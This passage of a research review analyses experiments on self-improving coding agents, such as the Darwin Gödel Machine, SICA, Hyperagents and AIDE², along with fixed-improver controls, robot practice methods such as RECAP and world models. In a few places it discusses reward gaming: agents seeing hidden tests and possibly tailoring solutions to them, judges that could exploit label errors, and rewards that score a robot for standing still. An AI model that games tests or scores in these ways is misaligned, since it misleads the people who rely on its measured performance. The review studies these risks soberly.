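| Full system | The parent | Any agent in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | The starting agent | Any agent in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best parent only | The parent | The top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The parent | The latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

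Without the archive, the agents still rewrote themselves but barely improved. Each new version built on the one before, so a harmful edit stayed in the code and made further improvement harder.

In the fixed-editor version, which is a fixed-improver control, the starting agent made every edit, however much the other agents had improved. The archive and the choice of parents worked as in the full system. This version improved quickly at first, then levelled off at 39 per cent on SWE-bench. It gained 19 points without any improvement in the improver, while the full system gained 30. The 11-point difference is the measured benefit of letting improved agents do the editing. On Polyglot, the fixed-editor version gained 14 points and the full system gained 10 more.

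The share of children that could still edit code is a more direct sign that the improved agents were better editors, because it measures the editing itself instead of the resulting benchmark score. Over 80 iterations, 41 children (51.3 per cent) could still edit code in the full system, against 26 (32.5 per cent) with the fixed editor. The full system therefore had more candidates for its best agent, which may account for part of the 11-point lead.

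Luo and colleagues call this control the closest analogue they found to R2, their test of whether an improved improver helps produce its own next improvement. Agents that had already improved produced better successors than the original agent could, which is roughly the result R2 requires. But the experiment differs from R2 in several ways that make it weaker evidence.

Most importantly, the agent that solves the tasks is also the improver. Fixing a bug in someone else's library and adding a tool to one's own harness are both coding tasks, so progress on the first carries over to the second. For example, an agent that can replace a single line will also make cleaner edits to its own code. This makes it a better improver, but doesn't require it to have learned anything about which kinds of changes make agents better. R2 is about those lessons, and Zhang and colleagues ran no version with the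 lessons frozen. A robot arm would not get this carry-over automatically, because practice at grasping mugs doesn't make it better at revising its own scoring rules.

The agents became better at carrying out requests but had no chance to become better at choosing them, because the o1 model, following a fixed prompt, decided what each parent should work on. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to having the agents diagnose their own failures, but they did not test this in the paper.

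Another weakness is that the benchmark that guided the search also supplied the final scores. The o1 model's input even included the hidden tests for the failed tasks when it wrote its requests. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and code changes and found no sign of solutions tailored to those tests, and the transfer results make it unlikely that the whole gain came from such tailoring. But the transfer tests compare the full system's best agent only with the starting agent, not with the fixed editor's best agent, so the 11-point difference hasn't been confirmed on new tasks.

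The finding is also limited because every improvement had to work through the same frozen language model. The experiment cannot show what would happen if an agent could also train a better model. Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because of the computing it would take.

The number of runs and the spending are less serious problems. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference from the 28 per cent scored in the single run with the fixed editor looks real. The paper reports no such repeats on SWE-bench. The run with the fixed editor cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system's. More money might have raised its score, though its progress had already slowed.

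### SICA and the missing control

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a similar system, SICA, at about the same time. In each round, the best agent so far edits its own code. The best agent is the one with the highest weighted score, in which benchmark results count for half and low cost and speed for a quarter each. In one 15-round run that cost about $7,000, the score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 to 53 per cent.

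The score rose unevenly, going from 44 to 27 to 53 per cent between rounds 12 and 14. With only 50 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score by seven points either way, so the peak probably overstates the agent's ability. Robeyns and colleagues add that much of the early gain came from faster file editing, which mattered because they stopped every attempt after five minutes. The agent improved little on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model already did well.

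The SICA experiments did not include a version in which the starting agent made every edit. The 36-point rise therefore cannot be divided, as the DGM's can, into gains that a fixed editor would have found anyway and gains that depended on the editor getting better. The DGM experiments suggest that the latter could be small. The version in which the top scorer always rewrites itself, which imitates SICA's approach, scored 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench, almost the same as the 39.0 per cent for a fixed editor with a full archive to work from. Nobody combined a fixed editor with the top-scorer rule, so it remains unclear how much self-rewriting adds when the search is narrow.

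Robeyns and colleagues also saw why a narrow search can stall. Early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to keep producing variations on it.

### Whether a good score predicts good descendants

SICA and the DGM both use coding scores to choose which agent to build on. This assumes that a better coder is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption and found only weak support for it.

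They took the finished family trees from searches of this kind and recorded the best score that any descendant of each agent reached. Then they measured how well the agent's own score predicted that result, using a correlation where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no linear relationship. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.28 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, it was 0.44 and 0.27. Squaring these figures shows that an agent's own score accounts for only about 7 to 19 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

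A better predictor is the share of all tests passed by an agent and its descendants combined. An agent that solves 30 per cent of its tasks but has many descendants that solve 50 per cent can rank above one that solves 45 per cent and has only weak descendants. This pooled score had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Wang and colleagues left out the whole branch containing the best descendant, because it would be circular to predict that agent from its own results.

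The advantage is less clear than those figures suggest. They give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without that weighting, the pooled score's correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, not far above 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM, although on Polyglot it rises to 0.87. The pooled score is also less noisy because it draws on many more tests than one agent's score. Some of the weakness of the individual scores may therefore come from testing each agent on too few tasks, rather than from a real difference between coding well and producing good successors.

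Even so, the finding helps explain why the DGM's archive was useful. If an agent's high score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do, a search that always builds on the top scorer will often choose badly. Sometimes building on weaker agents gives the search a chance to find descendants that perform better. The finding also means that a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that an agent has become better at improving itself.

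Wang and colleagues built their Huxley-Gödel Machine around the pooled score. It chooses parents by random draws that favour agents with successful families. It decides separately when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one further, so it can stop spending tests on a child that keeps failing. "Huxley" refers to the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade, a lineage with a common ancestor. Wang and colleagues prove that a program given the exact quality of each agent's best descendant could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, though an actual search can only estimate that quality. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no resources.

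In a direct comparison, all three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each had a budget of 800 test attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent, the DGM 53.3 and SICA 50.0, though SICA ran into repeated errors and stopped making progress after 360 attempts. The lead over the DGM is two tasks in a single run, which is too small to show which search is better. The difference in computing time was much larger, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours and the DGM 1,231. In a longer search from a stronger starting agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 40.1 per cent of 207 tasks not used in the search, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent.

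As Luo and colleagues point out, this study has no fixed-improver control either. Agents rewrote themselves under all three methods, so the comparison shows which agents are worth building on but not how much self-rewriting contributed.

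## Hyperagents and other systems that revise how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the prompt used to choose what to change was fixed, and the agents got better at improving themselves largely because their test tasks, like self-improvement, consisted of writing code. In 2026 several groups tried to remove these limits by making more of the improvement process editable.

### An improver that can edit itself

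In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a task agent and a meta agent in one program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the scored work, such as grading a proof. The meta agent is the improver, and it can edit any part of the program, including its own code. The researchers run the hyperagent inside the DGM's archive search.

The starting hyperagent is deliberately crude. Its task agent calls a language model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can read the earlier agents and their results, but it is not told how to use them. The program cannot change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or how parents are chosen.

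This extra freedom made little difference on Polyglot, the coding benchmark on which the DGM already worked. The hyperagents' score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent (the median of five runs), a gain similar to the DGM's. Tasks where skill doesn't carry over to editing code are a more informative test.

### Rewards for a simulated quadruped

One such task is reward design, which means writing the reward function that scores a robot's movements in reinforcement learning. Training makes high-scoring movements more likely, but the obvious reward function can fail. Suppose a four-legged robot should raise its torso as high as possible. If the reward equals torso height, the robot learns to stand tall instead of jumping, because crouching before a jump lowers the reward at first. A better function has to encourage the robot to crouch before it jumps.

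In the experiment, the task agent reads a task description and writes a reward function in Python. Reinforcement learning then uses that function to train a simulated Go2 quadruped. During the search, the agents wrote rewards only for walking forward at a set speed. In the final test, the best agent had to write rewards for torso height, a task it had not practiced.

This is the closest that these experiments come to robots, because the hyperagent writes the reward code that the quadruped's policy learns from, which is part of the robot's learning procedure. However, all the evidence comes from one robot body in one simulator.

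Zhang and colleagues ran each version of the search five times, with 100 iterations per run. In the control with a fixed improver, the starting meta agent made every edit.

| Version | Median test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagent that revises its improver | 0.372 | 0.355–0.436 |
| Improver fixed at the start | 0.213 | 0.180–0.348 |
| Self-revising, but without an archive | 0.116 | 0.000–0.348 |
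| DGM with instructions that people adapted to the task | 0.348 | 0.305–0.385 |

The starting agent scored 0.060, so self-revision roughly doubled the gain. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results, and report that the difference between 0.372 and 0.213 is significant at the 5 per cent level. If they paired the five runs, an exact two-sided test could not give a p-value below 0.0625, so significance would depend on a one-sided test or an approximation. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain with only five runs.

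The control was also easy to beat, because its improver was never more than a one-line instruction. When people adapted the DGM's instructions to the task, the median score was 0.348, which is not significantly different from the hyperagent's. Self-revision therefore turned a crude improver into one about as good as the version adapted by hand. But the score may understate the difference in behaviour. Rewarding height alone also scores 0.348, with the robot standing still. The adapted DGM often failed to get beyond standing, whereas the hyperagents' rewards almost always made the robot jump.

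In the same runs, the agents also practised predicting whether conferences would accept papers. The starting agent scored zero on that task because it gave its answers in the wrong format. An agent that failed an early check on either task received zeros for the remaining trials on both. Part of the fixed improver's poor result may therefore come from its trouble with predicting acceptance.

### Moving the improver to a new subject

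Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improvers had learned anything general. They took one hyperagent from each of the five runs, choosing hyperagents whose descendants had improved a lot on them. The meta agents of these hyperagents then built graders for olympiad mathematics. A grader reads a problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines and an attempted proof, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. The grader's score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

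The meta agent stayed frozen for all 50 iterations, so the test measured how well it improved graders, not how well it improved itself. The researchers also transferred each half of the hyperagent separately.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in score | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
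| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

This is better evidence than the quadruped result. The runs in the first and third rows had the same starting grader, language model and number of iterations, and differed only in the improver. Every run that received only an experienced meta agent gained more than every run that received nothing. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calls this kind of comparison a swap test, and requires one before accepting that an improver has got better. A control with a fixed improver shows only that letting the improver change helped over a whole run.

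The evolved meta agents had added tools for tracking scores and a memory for lessons. According to one note in the memory, an earlier change to the paper reviewer had over-corrected, so the reviewer accepted 94 per cent of papers. R1 is meant to test lessons like this. But the transfer replaced the improver's whole code, so it cannot separate the value of lessons from that of better tools.

The 0.62 gain is also less impressive than it looks. The starting grader scored zero because it, too, answered in the wrong format, so an improver could gain a lot just by fixing the format. The benchmark's own hand-written grader scores 0.670, slightly above the transferred hyperagents' 0.630.

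The advantage also shrank with time. In a longer test of 200 iterations, where hyperagents could keep revising their improvers, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting afresh reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Experience seems to have given the improver a head start, but there is no clear sign that it raised the final score.

### Judges that evolve with the agents

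Hyperagents cannot change the tests that score them. Alex Iacob, a PhD student at Cambridge, argues in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that a fixed test eventually limits an agent's improvement, because the agent can learn everything the test can detect. Some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no objective test.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the judge evolve too. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each program in the archive contains task agents, judges and a meta agent that can edit them all. The search runs in periods called epochs:

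1. One judge stays frozen throughout an epoch and scores every task agent, so the scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the search creates new judges and tests them on a *ground-truth anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For a code reviewer, these are code changes already labelled as accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the judge with the best score on the anchor takes over. A tie keeps the old judge.
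4. The search deletes every score that depended on the old judge and keeps the rest.

Step 3 compares judges by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*), where *S* is the number of correct verdicts and *F* the number of wrong ones. A judge that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 0.53, while one that is right on 70 of 100 gets about 0.62 and wins. If every estimate is within *η* of the judge's true score on the anchor, replacing a judge can lower that true score by at most 2*η*. This guarantee covers only the anchor, so a judge could still exploit mistakes in the labels.

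Some searches score reviewers on more than the anchor. When a new reviewer replaces an old one, work that the old one accepted becomes extra test cases, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting it. For scientific papers, this produced a reviewer that accepted human-written and AI-written work at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate on the labelled papers.

The main coding experiment used DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and included this pool. The best coder from the search with changing judges passed 82.1 per cent of the held-out tasks, against 75.0 per cent for a search with fixed judges. Both used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. But Iacob and colleagues compared only one search of each kind, and the two performed about equally at equal cost. The lead appeared later, when the fixed-judge search stopped improving. On Polyglot, the lead was 1.8 points (71.7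 per cent against 69.9). The improver could edit itself in both searches, so these results measure the benefit of changing the judge.

They also repeated the quadruped task, but changed the training exercise instead of the judge. After the first epoch, the simulator put a gradually larger obstacle in the walking robot's path. They ran five searches with the obstacle and five without it, with six test trials per search. On the torso-height test, rewards from the searches with the obstacle averaged 0.365, compared with 0.306 for those without it. All five searches with the obstacle produced jumping, as did three of the five without it.

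Given that eight of the ten searches produced jumping, a split at least this uneven would occur about 44 per cent of the time even if the obstacle made no difference. The obstacle searches also used 11 per cent more tokens. A harder walking exercise may well help, because getting past an obstacle is more like jumping than walking on flat ground is, but five searches are too few to establish this.

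### A tie in AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which carries out research tasks such as training a model to a target score. In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's grade on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. It also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks.

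The engineers' agent was the outer agent throughout this run, so the seven improvements came from a fixed improver working on successively better agents. To find out whether an evolved agent was also a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test". They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of three new searches and the engineers' agent in charge of three others. All six searches started from the same inner agent and ran for 50 steps.

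Final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The evolved agent approached its final level after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive. Chance affects both how well an inner agent's search goes and how the system grades its solution, so one lucky grade can make a worse agent the starting point for every later rewrite.

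The tie does not show that the improver failed to improve, because the evolved agent was compared with the product of two years of engineering. A fixed-improver control would instead have used the agent's own simple ancestor as the improver. If that ancestor had finished well below 0.780, the same result would be evidence that the improver had gotten better.

### Self-revision without testing

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, studied an improver that edits another agent's harness after reading records of that agent's failures. In some runs, the improver could also rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes, and in some it could try a draft edit on a training task before submitting it. They tested each harness three times on 108 recent programming tasks.

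| Can the improver revise itself? | Can it test drafts? | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 39.2% |
| Yes | No | 31.8% |
| No | Yes | 39.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 41.1% |

Without draft tests, the self-revising improver never produced a harness that beat the starting one on the validation tasks, so the selection rule returned the starting harness. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy results led the improver to write wrong lessons into its own instructions.

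The starting harness scored 34.0 per cent in an earlier measurement and 31.8 per cent in the second, which the table shows. That 2.2-point gap is noise. Self-revision with draft tests added only 1.2 points, which is less than the gap, and each row comes from a single run. The experiment gives some reason to distrust untested self-revision, but little evidence that tested self-revision helps.

The full VERSE system adds tools for replaying a failure and for changing one step to see whether it was the cause. Wang and colleagues added the system to four existing improvers and tested each on two sets of tasks. Self-revision raised the score in three of the eight cases and lowered it in five. On average, it lowered scores by 0.8 points on Python tasks like those used in training and raised them by 3.3 points on newer tasks in five languages.

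The logs show a clearer change in behaviour. Self-revising improvers learned to check that an edit hadn't broken anything. They included a task that already worked in 34 of 81 tests of their drafts, compared with 2 of 89 for fixed improvers. But their drafts fixed the intended failures about as rarely as those of fixed improvers, in 9 of 81 tests compared with 8 of 89.

A similar rule appeared in *Skill∞* (2026), a system that refines its own procedure for improving agents' written skills. The refined procedure accepts a fix only if a trial run shows progress on the failure it targets. It reached a pass rate of 60.7 per cent on the SkillsBench benchmark, against 55.9 per cent with the original procedure. A coding agent can run such trials easily, but a robot would need physical attempts, so its improver would often have to revise itself on weaker evidence.

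### What fixed-improver controls have shown so far

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) provides two more controls. Its agents descend from the DGM's starting agent and revise themselves using only records of earlier editing sessions, without benchmark scores. Each search produces two final agents, and the table gives their average.

| Experiment | Improver revises itself | Improver fixed | Searches per version |
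|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench Verified | 50.0% | 39.0% | 1 |
| Hyperagents, quadruped rewards | 0.372 | 0.213 | 5 |
| SelfSearch with GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 74.6% | 1 |
| SelfSearch with DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench Verified | 86.7% | 83.8% | 1 |
| VERSE study with draft tests, programming tasks | 41.1% | 39.8% | 1 |

All five comparisons favour the self-revising improver, but the last three differences are small. In SelfSearch, the differences are about 2 and 3.5 tasks out of 120. With GPT-5.6, one of the two final agents did slightly better under the fixed improver.

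Yang and colleagues also ran the search without the records of earlier sessions, which is close to a frozen-knowledge control. The scores were 74.2 and 83.8 per cent, so the records improved the results about as little as the self-revision did.

The large differences come from the experiments that began with the crudest improvers, a one-line instruction in Hyperagents and an agent with two basic tools in the DGM. SelfSearch and VERSE used newer models and gained between one and three points. This may be because self-revision mostly fixes obvious weaknesses, and capable improvers have fewer of them. But the experiments also differ in their tasks and budgets, so the pattern is only suggestive. To test whether the starting improver matters, researchers would have to run the same search several times from a weak improver and several times from a strong one. Of the 90 studies in *Auditing the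 Product, Not the Recursion* that call their own system RSI, only 22 per cent evaluated two or more reruns of the full improvement loop.

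## RECAP and robots that learn from deployment

Most robots that improve through practice use a fixed learning procedure written by people. A prominent example is RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RECAP to train a vision-language-action model (VLA), which then made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home, and assembled boxes that a factory used for its packaging.

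### How RECAP works

RECAP starts with a VLA trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and types of robot. For each new task, people record further demonstrations and train the model on them. Each round of practice then has three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. Some attempts run without help. In others, an operator watches and takes control when the robot makes a mistake. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure.
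2. A second network, the value model, trains on everything collected for the task so far, including demonstrations, unaided attempts and corrections. It learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish, and failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. The value model scores the actions in this pool, and the policy trains on the whole pool with the scores attached.

The score is the action's *advantage*, which measures how much faster or slower the robot progressed than the value model expected. If *V* is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, then

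A = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50

Suppose the value model predicts that a half-folded shirt will take another 1,000 steps to finish. If it predicts 900 more after the robot has taken 50 steps, the advantage is −900 + 1,000 − 50 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the shirt slips during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150.

RECAP labels actions that score above a threshold "positive" and the rest "negative", and the policy receives the label as text alongside its instructions. Human corrections always count as positive. Training can also use mistakes, because the policy learns to associate them with the negative label. When the robot works on its own, RECAP sets the label to positive, which steers the policy toward actions like those that turned out better than predicted.

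In every round, both networks start again from their original pretrained versions, which Amin and colleagues found helped to avoid drift. Later rounds therefore use the data from earlier rounds but not their weights.

### What practice added

The table compares each final policy with the same model before practice. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rises if the robot gets faster or more reliable.

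| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 unaided in each of two rounds | Throughput up by 50% |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections, in one round | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
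| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round before it doubled.

These results are strong evidence that practice improved the robots' behaviour. They come from real hardware and long tasks, and they cover both speed and reliability. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that the robot's own attempts helped, because operators gave no corrections during practice. The robot had become nearly as fast as they were, which made useful corrections difficult. People still labelled the outcomes and reset the scene.

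In another experiment, Amin and colleagues used a strict version of the laundry task to remove one fault, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. In the main text, they attribute this to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, which makes the result harder to interpret.

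### Why RECAP is not recursive

Han and colleagues define fixed-process learning as learning in which the improver stays the same from one round to the next. RECAP fits this definition. Its value model changes in every round, but only because the same training rule runs on more data.

People made any changes to the rule itself. They usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts, training on demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, so they raised the threshold until only about 10 per cent counted. A recursive system would have to adjust its own learning procedure to fix weaknesses like this, and get better at doing so.

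Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two older methods of training a policy from scored actions, using the same practice data for all three. RECAP achieved by far the highest throughput. The older methods started from a different version of the pretrained model, so the comparison is not fully matched. Even a fully matched comparison would show only that people had invented a better training procedure.

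### RoboCat and the limits of self-generated data

RoboCat (2023), an earlier general-purpose robot policy, came closer to helping build its own successor. Its makers fine-tuned copies of it on demonstrations of new tasks. The copies then practised those tasks, generating more data that the makers used to train the next general-purpose policy. On all four real-world tasks in one comparison, a model trained with the extra data beat one trained on the demonstrations alone.

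The robot's experience therefore helped train another learner, which goes beyond improving how the robot grasps or folds. But people designed the cycle, and the comparison does not show that the new policy would generate better training data than the old one. To test that, researchers would have to give both policies the same new tasks and train matched learners on the data from each.

Self-generated data can also stop helping. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) studied a simpler cycle, in which a policy learns from human demonstrations, attempts the task, and trains again on its successes. The study covered two real and five simulated tasks, with over 100 hours of autonomous collection. Gains were on the order of 10 per cent and usually levelled off as the data grew. Further rounds sometimes helped and sometimes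 made the policy worse. A small number of extra human demonstrations often did more good than ten times as much autonomous data.

One reason is that keeping only successes fills the data with situations the policy already handles. Suppose an arm tries to grasp a mug 100 times in the middle of a table and succeeds 90 times, then tries 100 times near the edge and succeeds 10 times. The filter keeps 90 examples from the middle and only 10 from the edge, where the arm most needs practice.

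When Mirchandani and colleagues had the policy collect more successes from starting positions close to those where it had failed, the results were no better than with random positions. Human demonstrations from the failed positions helped more than the same number from random positions. This is probably because the policy could only repeat solutions it already found occasionally, while people could show it new ones.

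Setting up the autonomous collection also took a lot of human work. The group first tried folding socks, but a success detector trained partly on 700 hand-labelled attempts still made errors 10 to 20 per cent of the time. They then tried hanging an oven mitt on a hook. The success rate of an unchanged policy fell over several hundred attempts and recovered after the mitt rested for several hours, probably because handling had deformed the mitt. The mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach about once every 100 attempts, until they tied a string to it so the robot could pull it back. In the end they used rigid objects for the main experiments.

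These experiments trained small, single-task policies from scratch. RECAP starts with a large pretrained model and also learns from failures and corrections, so the plateau may not apply to it.

### Two collectors with equal success

If the plateau occurs because some situations are missing from the data, choosing situations better should help. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, using a method called PLD ("Probe, Learn, Distill").

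PLD freezes a base policy and uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusts the policy's movements. To record training data, it runs the base policy alone for a random number of steps and then switches the adjustments on, so the recordings include recoveries from the awkward positions that the base policy tends to get into. PLD then trains the base policy on these recordings.

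On a real robot arm, Xiao and colleagues compared PLD with RLPD, an existing reinforcement learning method that doesn't build on the base policy's movements. Within two hours, both methods produced controllers that succeeded every time at picking up a cube and inserting a peg. Each controller then recorded 200 successful demonstrations. Policies trained on either set, or on human demonstrations, all inserted the peg in 30 of 30 trials, but they differed greatly on the cube:

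| Source of the training data | Cube picked up |
|---|---|
| PLD | 30 of 30 |
| RLPD | 16 of 30 |
| Human demonstrations | 10 of 30 |

The weaker policies often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. Only the PLD recordings included that corner and showed how to get out of it.

The two controllers learned in different ways and recorded different situations, so this comparison alone cannot show that the awkward starts caused the difference. A simulated experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports that explanation. They changed only how long the base policy could run before the switch. Longer runs improved the trained policy until they reached about 60 per cent of an attempt, and beyond that they made it worse.

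This matters for recursive self-improvement because an improver has to choose how to collect data. Both controllers succeed 100 per cent of the time, so their success rates don't show which one produces better training data. To find out, the improver would have to train a policy on each controller's recordings and test both policies, which takes much more robot time. Coding agents have a similar problem, since an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

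### Whether more robots would be enough

A practical argument for keeping the training recipe fixed and adding robots is that a larger fleet encounters rare situations more often, and every robot benefits when the shared policy improves. Results from 2026 give this argument some support.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking shelves, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. Their system kept updating the policy while the robots worked, whereas RECAP collects a batch of data and then retrains. After four hours, which produced about 60 hours of robot data, the policy's average score was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the group's own version of RECAP and 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations.

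Much of this gain came before deployment, when training on stored data, including past failures, raised the score to 0.88. Practice helped most on the four longest tasks, where it raised the average score from 0.79 to 0.91. Human raters gave half credit for steps that the robot completed imperfectly or on a second try, so these scores are not simple success rates. Operators also stepped in to correct the robots during practice.

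*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used no human corrections, though people still labelled outcomes and reset the scenes. In one task, 96 robots practised placing a phone and its accessories in a box and closing it. They made 9,834 attempts in less than eight hours, which raised the success rate from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. People operating the robots remotely succeeded about 75 per cent of the time.

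A company that wants phones packed may therefore see little reason to build a recursive system. The fixed recipe already outperforms its human operators, and comparing improvers would take robot time away from collecting useful data.

However, the results of the same experiments depended heavily on how the training data was sampled. The method takes up to three seconds of recording from just before each failure and searches the successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the robots did in those moments. With 16 robots, this raised the success rate on the phone task from 79.2 per cent to 86.7 per cent. Sampling the successful attempts uniformly instead lowered it to 64.2 per cent. The policy was built on a large pretrained model, so pretraining alone evidently does not prevent the problems that Mirchandani and colleagues found.

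Using failures to choose which successes to learn from added 22.5 points, while going from 16 robots to 96 added 11.6. On this task, the better training method therefore helped more than a sixfold increase in robots, although the larger fleet had little room left to improve. With only eight robots, even the full method left the policy worse than before on two of the five tasks. The experiment kept collection time per robot fixed, so it can't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more data.

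Much of the improvement came from human teaching, before the fleet began to practise alone. Operators' corrections raised average success across the five tasks from 36.3 to 81.0 per cent, and autonomous practice then raised it to 97.3 per cent. Each policy covers one task on one model of robot, so a new task requires new demonstrations and corrections, and perhaps new training settings.

Engineers or a fixed search could also find better recipes, so none of this proves that robots need recursive self-improvement. A learned improver would be most useful where tasks change too often for people to keep adjusting the recipe by hand. To find out whether it is worth using, researchers would have to give it and a team of engineers the same new tasks and the same amount of robot time, including the time the improver spent learning. Neither fleet study made that comparison.

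## World models for planning and practice

The robots that learned to pack phones needed thousands of real attempts. A world model could replace some of those attempts, because a robot can try actions inside the model instead of on the table.

Engineers train a world model on recordings of what a robot saw and did. The model takes the camera image at one moment and the action that followed, and predicts what comes next. Training reduces the difference between its prediction and the recording. Nobody has to label the attempts as successes or failures. Failed attempts are useful too, because they show what happens when a grasp slips.

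A finished model has three main uses:

- **Planning:** The robot compares the predicted results of several actions and carries out the best one.
- **Practice:** A policy acts inside the model and learns from the imagined rollouts.
- **Judging:** Researchers run a policy inside the model to estimate how well it would do on the real robot.

One model can serve several of these uses. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes DreamDojo, a large video model that runs at about 11 frames a second. That is fast enough for planning, evaluating policies and live remote control of a robot.

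### Predicting pixels or something simpler

Practising inside a learned model goes back at least to Dyna, a 1990 program. The best-known modern version is David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's, from 2018. Their model compressed each video frame into a short code, from which it could rebuild the frame, and predicted the next code. The historical essay *World Models* (2026) reports that in a version of the shooting game Doom, an agent trained entirely inside the model did better than one trained in the game itself.

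A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, never has to rebuild the picture. An encoder *E* turns the image *x* at time *t* into a list of numbers, *zₜ = E(xₜ)*, called its representation. A predictor *P* then estimates the next representation from the current one and the action *aₜ*, and training reduces the error

‖ P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖

Without pixels to rebuild, the encoder can leave out details that no model could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But it can also leave out so much that it turns every image into the same numbers, in which case the prediction error is zero and the model learns nothing. Much of the research on JEPAs concerns ways to prevent this collapse.

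### V-JEPA 2 plans toward a picture

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind at Meta. Its encoder first learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting the representations of hidden patches. The targets came from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, to prevent collapse. The team then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included failures and had no labels for task or success.

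A person gives the robot its goal as a picture, such as a photograph of the gripper holding the cup. The planner looks for actions *a* that minimise

ℰ(a) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

where *s* is the position of the robot's hand, *z* represents the current image and *z_goal* the goal image. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. When planning one action ahead, a step goes as follows:

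1. The encoder converts the current image and the goal image into representations.
2. The planner draws 800 random actions, each moving the hand by at most about 13 centimetres.
3. The predictor estimates the representation that would follow each action, and the planner measures its distance from the goal.
4. The planner draws 800 new actions similar to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds in all.
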